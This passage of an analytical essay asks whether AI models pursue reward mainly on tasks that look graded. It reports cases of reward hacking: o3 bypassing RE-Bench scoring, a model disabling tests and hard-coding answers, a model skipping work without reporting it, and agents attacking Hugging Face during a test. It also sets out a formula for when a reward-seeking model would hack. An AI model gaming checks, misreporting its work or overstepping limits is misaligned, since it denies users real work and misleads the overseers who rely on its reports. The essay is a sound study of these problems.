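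Pursuit of reward is easier to recognise in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents had some false beliefs about how the scorer worked and seemed to want mainly to understand it, not to steal the answers.

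### When a task looks graded

To reconcile these observations, nostalgebraist suggests that models recognise tasks that look graded and pursue a score only in those tasks. Training tasks have a recognisable form, as school exams and job interviews do. Their designers have little reason to disguise them, since the model needs to know what counts as doing well. On this view, Sol knows how to pursue a score but doesn't look for one when a task doesn't look graded.

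He supports this with an informal comparison, which he calls anecdotal and hasn't studied systematically. When he asked models, mostly Claude, to improve something and gave them a judge's numerical score, they fixated on the score and exploited its flaws. When he removed the score and gave them the judge's criteria as a guide to the kind of thing he wanted, the results were closer to what he had in mind, though perhaps slightly worse by the judge's standard.

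METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported a similar result earlier. It found that o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, but in roughly 30 per cent of runs on the research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench. In RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may also have prompted the model to consider bypassing it. The difference could therefore reflect opportunity as much as any switch to pursuing reward.

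One reader of the essay thought that supervision mattered more than grading. Training tasks tend to be long and unsupervised, while everyday users usually give short tasks and correct the model often. The reader had left a model to work until several hundred tests passed, and found that it had disabled 15 as "impossible" and hard-coded the answers to 10 more. But passing the tests was also an explicit score, so the example fits either explanation. Separating the two would require comparing long unsupervised tasks that have no score with short supervised tasks that do.

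It is also unclear why a model trained so heavily on graded tasks would behave well elsewhere. According to nostalgebraist, it is remarkably lucky that programming skill carried over to ordinary work and ruthlessness mostly didn't. Greenblatt describes a less comforting possibility. Companies prefer training methods that produce well-behaved models in use, and this can favour a model that games its training but not its work for customers.

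Another commenter guessed that much everyday helpfulness also comes from reinforcement learning, with realistic prompts and graders whose criteria are hard to predict. A model that planned for such a grader might do what the user wanted as the safest way to score well. If so, good behaviour in ordinary use wouldn't show that the model had stopped pursuing reward. This possibility weakens nostalgebraist's inference from Sol's good conduct, though it doesn't explain why annoying habits persist despite complaints.

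### Telling a model not to exploit the scorer

If a model hacks because it misunderstands what the user will accept, clearer instructions should stop it. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project for a BlueDot course, tested this with o3 on a RE-Bench task to speed up a training program. A language-model judge found hacking in all ten runs. In one visible piece of reasoning, o3 wrote that "real training is unnecessary for scoring". Clarifying the instructions didn't help, but an instruction the author calls more situational reduced the hacking to three runs in ten.

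A drop from ten to three is unlikely to be chance, but three in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The author describes the project as a lightweight evaluation. More recently, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on impossible tasks. Greenblatt notes that the model hacked about 20 per cent of the time despite clear instructions not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models.

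It is tempting to conclude that a model which hacks after being told not to must be acting from habit. But a model that plans for reward will follow the instruction only if it believes that the grader enforces it. Suppose it thinks that an honest attempt passes with probability h, that a hack passes with probability 0.9 if the grader doesn't look for hacks, and that the grader looks for hacks and fails them with probability c. It will hack whenever

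0.9(1 − c) > h

If an honest attempt has a 60 per cent chance of passing, the model will hack only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is below one-third. If an honest attempt has a 5 per cent chance, the model will hack unless it is more than about 94 per cent sure of enforcement. On an impossible task, an honest attempt has no chance of passing, so the model will hack if it has any doubt about enforcement. This assumes that honestly reporting failure earns no reward, which is how a simple test suite would score it.

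A planner, like a model hacking out of habit, would ignore instructions not to hack on impossible tasks, especially if it had often been given such instructions in training and then rewarded for hacking. Ignoring the instructions on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about which kind of model we have. Varying the difficulty and the evidence of enforcement while keeping the instruction the same would be more informative. A planner should stop hacking as honest success becomes more likely or enforcement more certain. A habit could also depend on difficulty, if hacking had been rewarded mainly on difficult tasks, but it shouldn't change at the first credible evidence that the grader has changed. The model may not find a statement in the prompt credible, as when o3 dismissed a promised human review as a bluff.

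Compliance is also hard to interpret. In the seven runs where o3 seemed to make a genuine attempt, it may have respected the instruction, or it may have guessed that the test rewarded honesty, since the author found signs that it knew it was being evaluated.

### Rates in ordinary use

OpenAI confirmed metagaming in real use in about 0.01 per cent of conversations with its coding agent Codex and about 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT turns. These rates can't be converted into a common unit. If metagaming remarks occurred independently in 0.03 per cent of turns, about 0.3 per cent of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one. If the remarks clustered in a few conversations, that share would be much lower.

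Both rates exclude any cases the automated flagging missed. In the confirmed cases, the model never showed awareness that it was in real use. The low rates fit nostalgebraist's impression that models rarely speculate about graders in his work. But they provide little evidence about reflexes, which don't need written reasoning, or about whether a model considers its grader without writing about it.

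### What evidence from use lacks

Outsiders don't know what a deployed agent's training rewarded, whereas Arditi and colleagues could tell that their loan model had learned to favour Canadians because they had written the rule themselves. Greenblatt guesses that Opus earned reward for skipping the parts of a task where it might visibly fail, and for not mentioning that it had done so. If he is right, the early stopping could be either a reflex or pursuit of reward. Otherwise, some of it may be poor judgement about when a large task is complete.

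Everyday use also has no controls. When a model ignores a complaint or invents an excuse, nobody sees what it would have done on the same task if it had believed something different about the grader. The closest thing to a control in this dispute is nostalgebraist's comparison of a score with written guidance, which kept the criteria roughly constant. But only the score gave the model feedback after each attempt, so a change in behaviour need not come from recognising a graded task.

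The samples are unrepresentative too. Greenblatt says his use is unusual, since he gives models very hard tasks and often leaves them to run on their own. METR chooses tasks to measure ability. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the frequencies from its searches for misbehaviour, because it deliberately looked for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models.

Such differences can give two people opposite impressions of the same model, even if both report their experience accurately. Suppose a model cheats on 30 per cent of long, unsupervised, difficult tasks and on 0.1 per cent of everything else. If such tasks make up 1 per cent of what someone gives it, the model will cheat on about 0.4 per cent of their work, and they may never notice. If such tasks make up half, it will cheat on about 15 per cent.

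Developers could do better, because they know what their graders rewarded and can randomly sample real tasks. They could give copies of a model opposite beliefs about what graders prefer, run each copy on the same tasks with and without a visible score, and count how many of the faults change with the belief.
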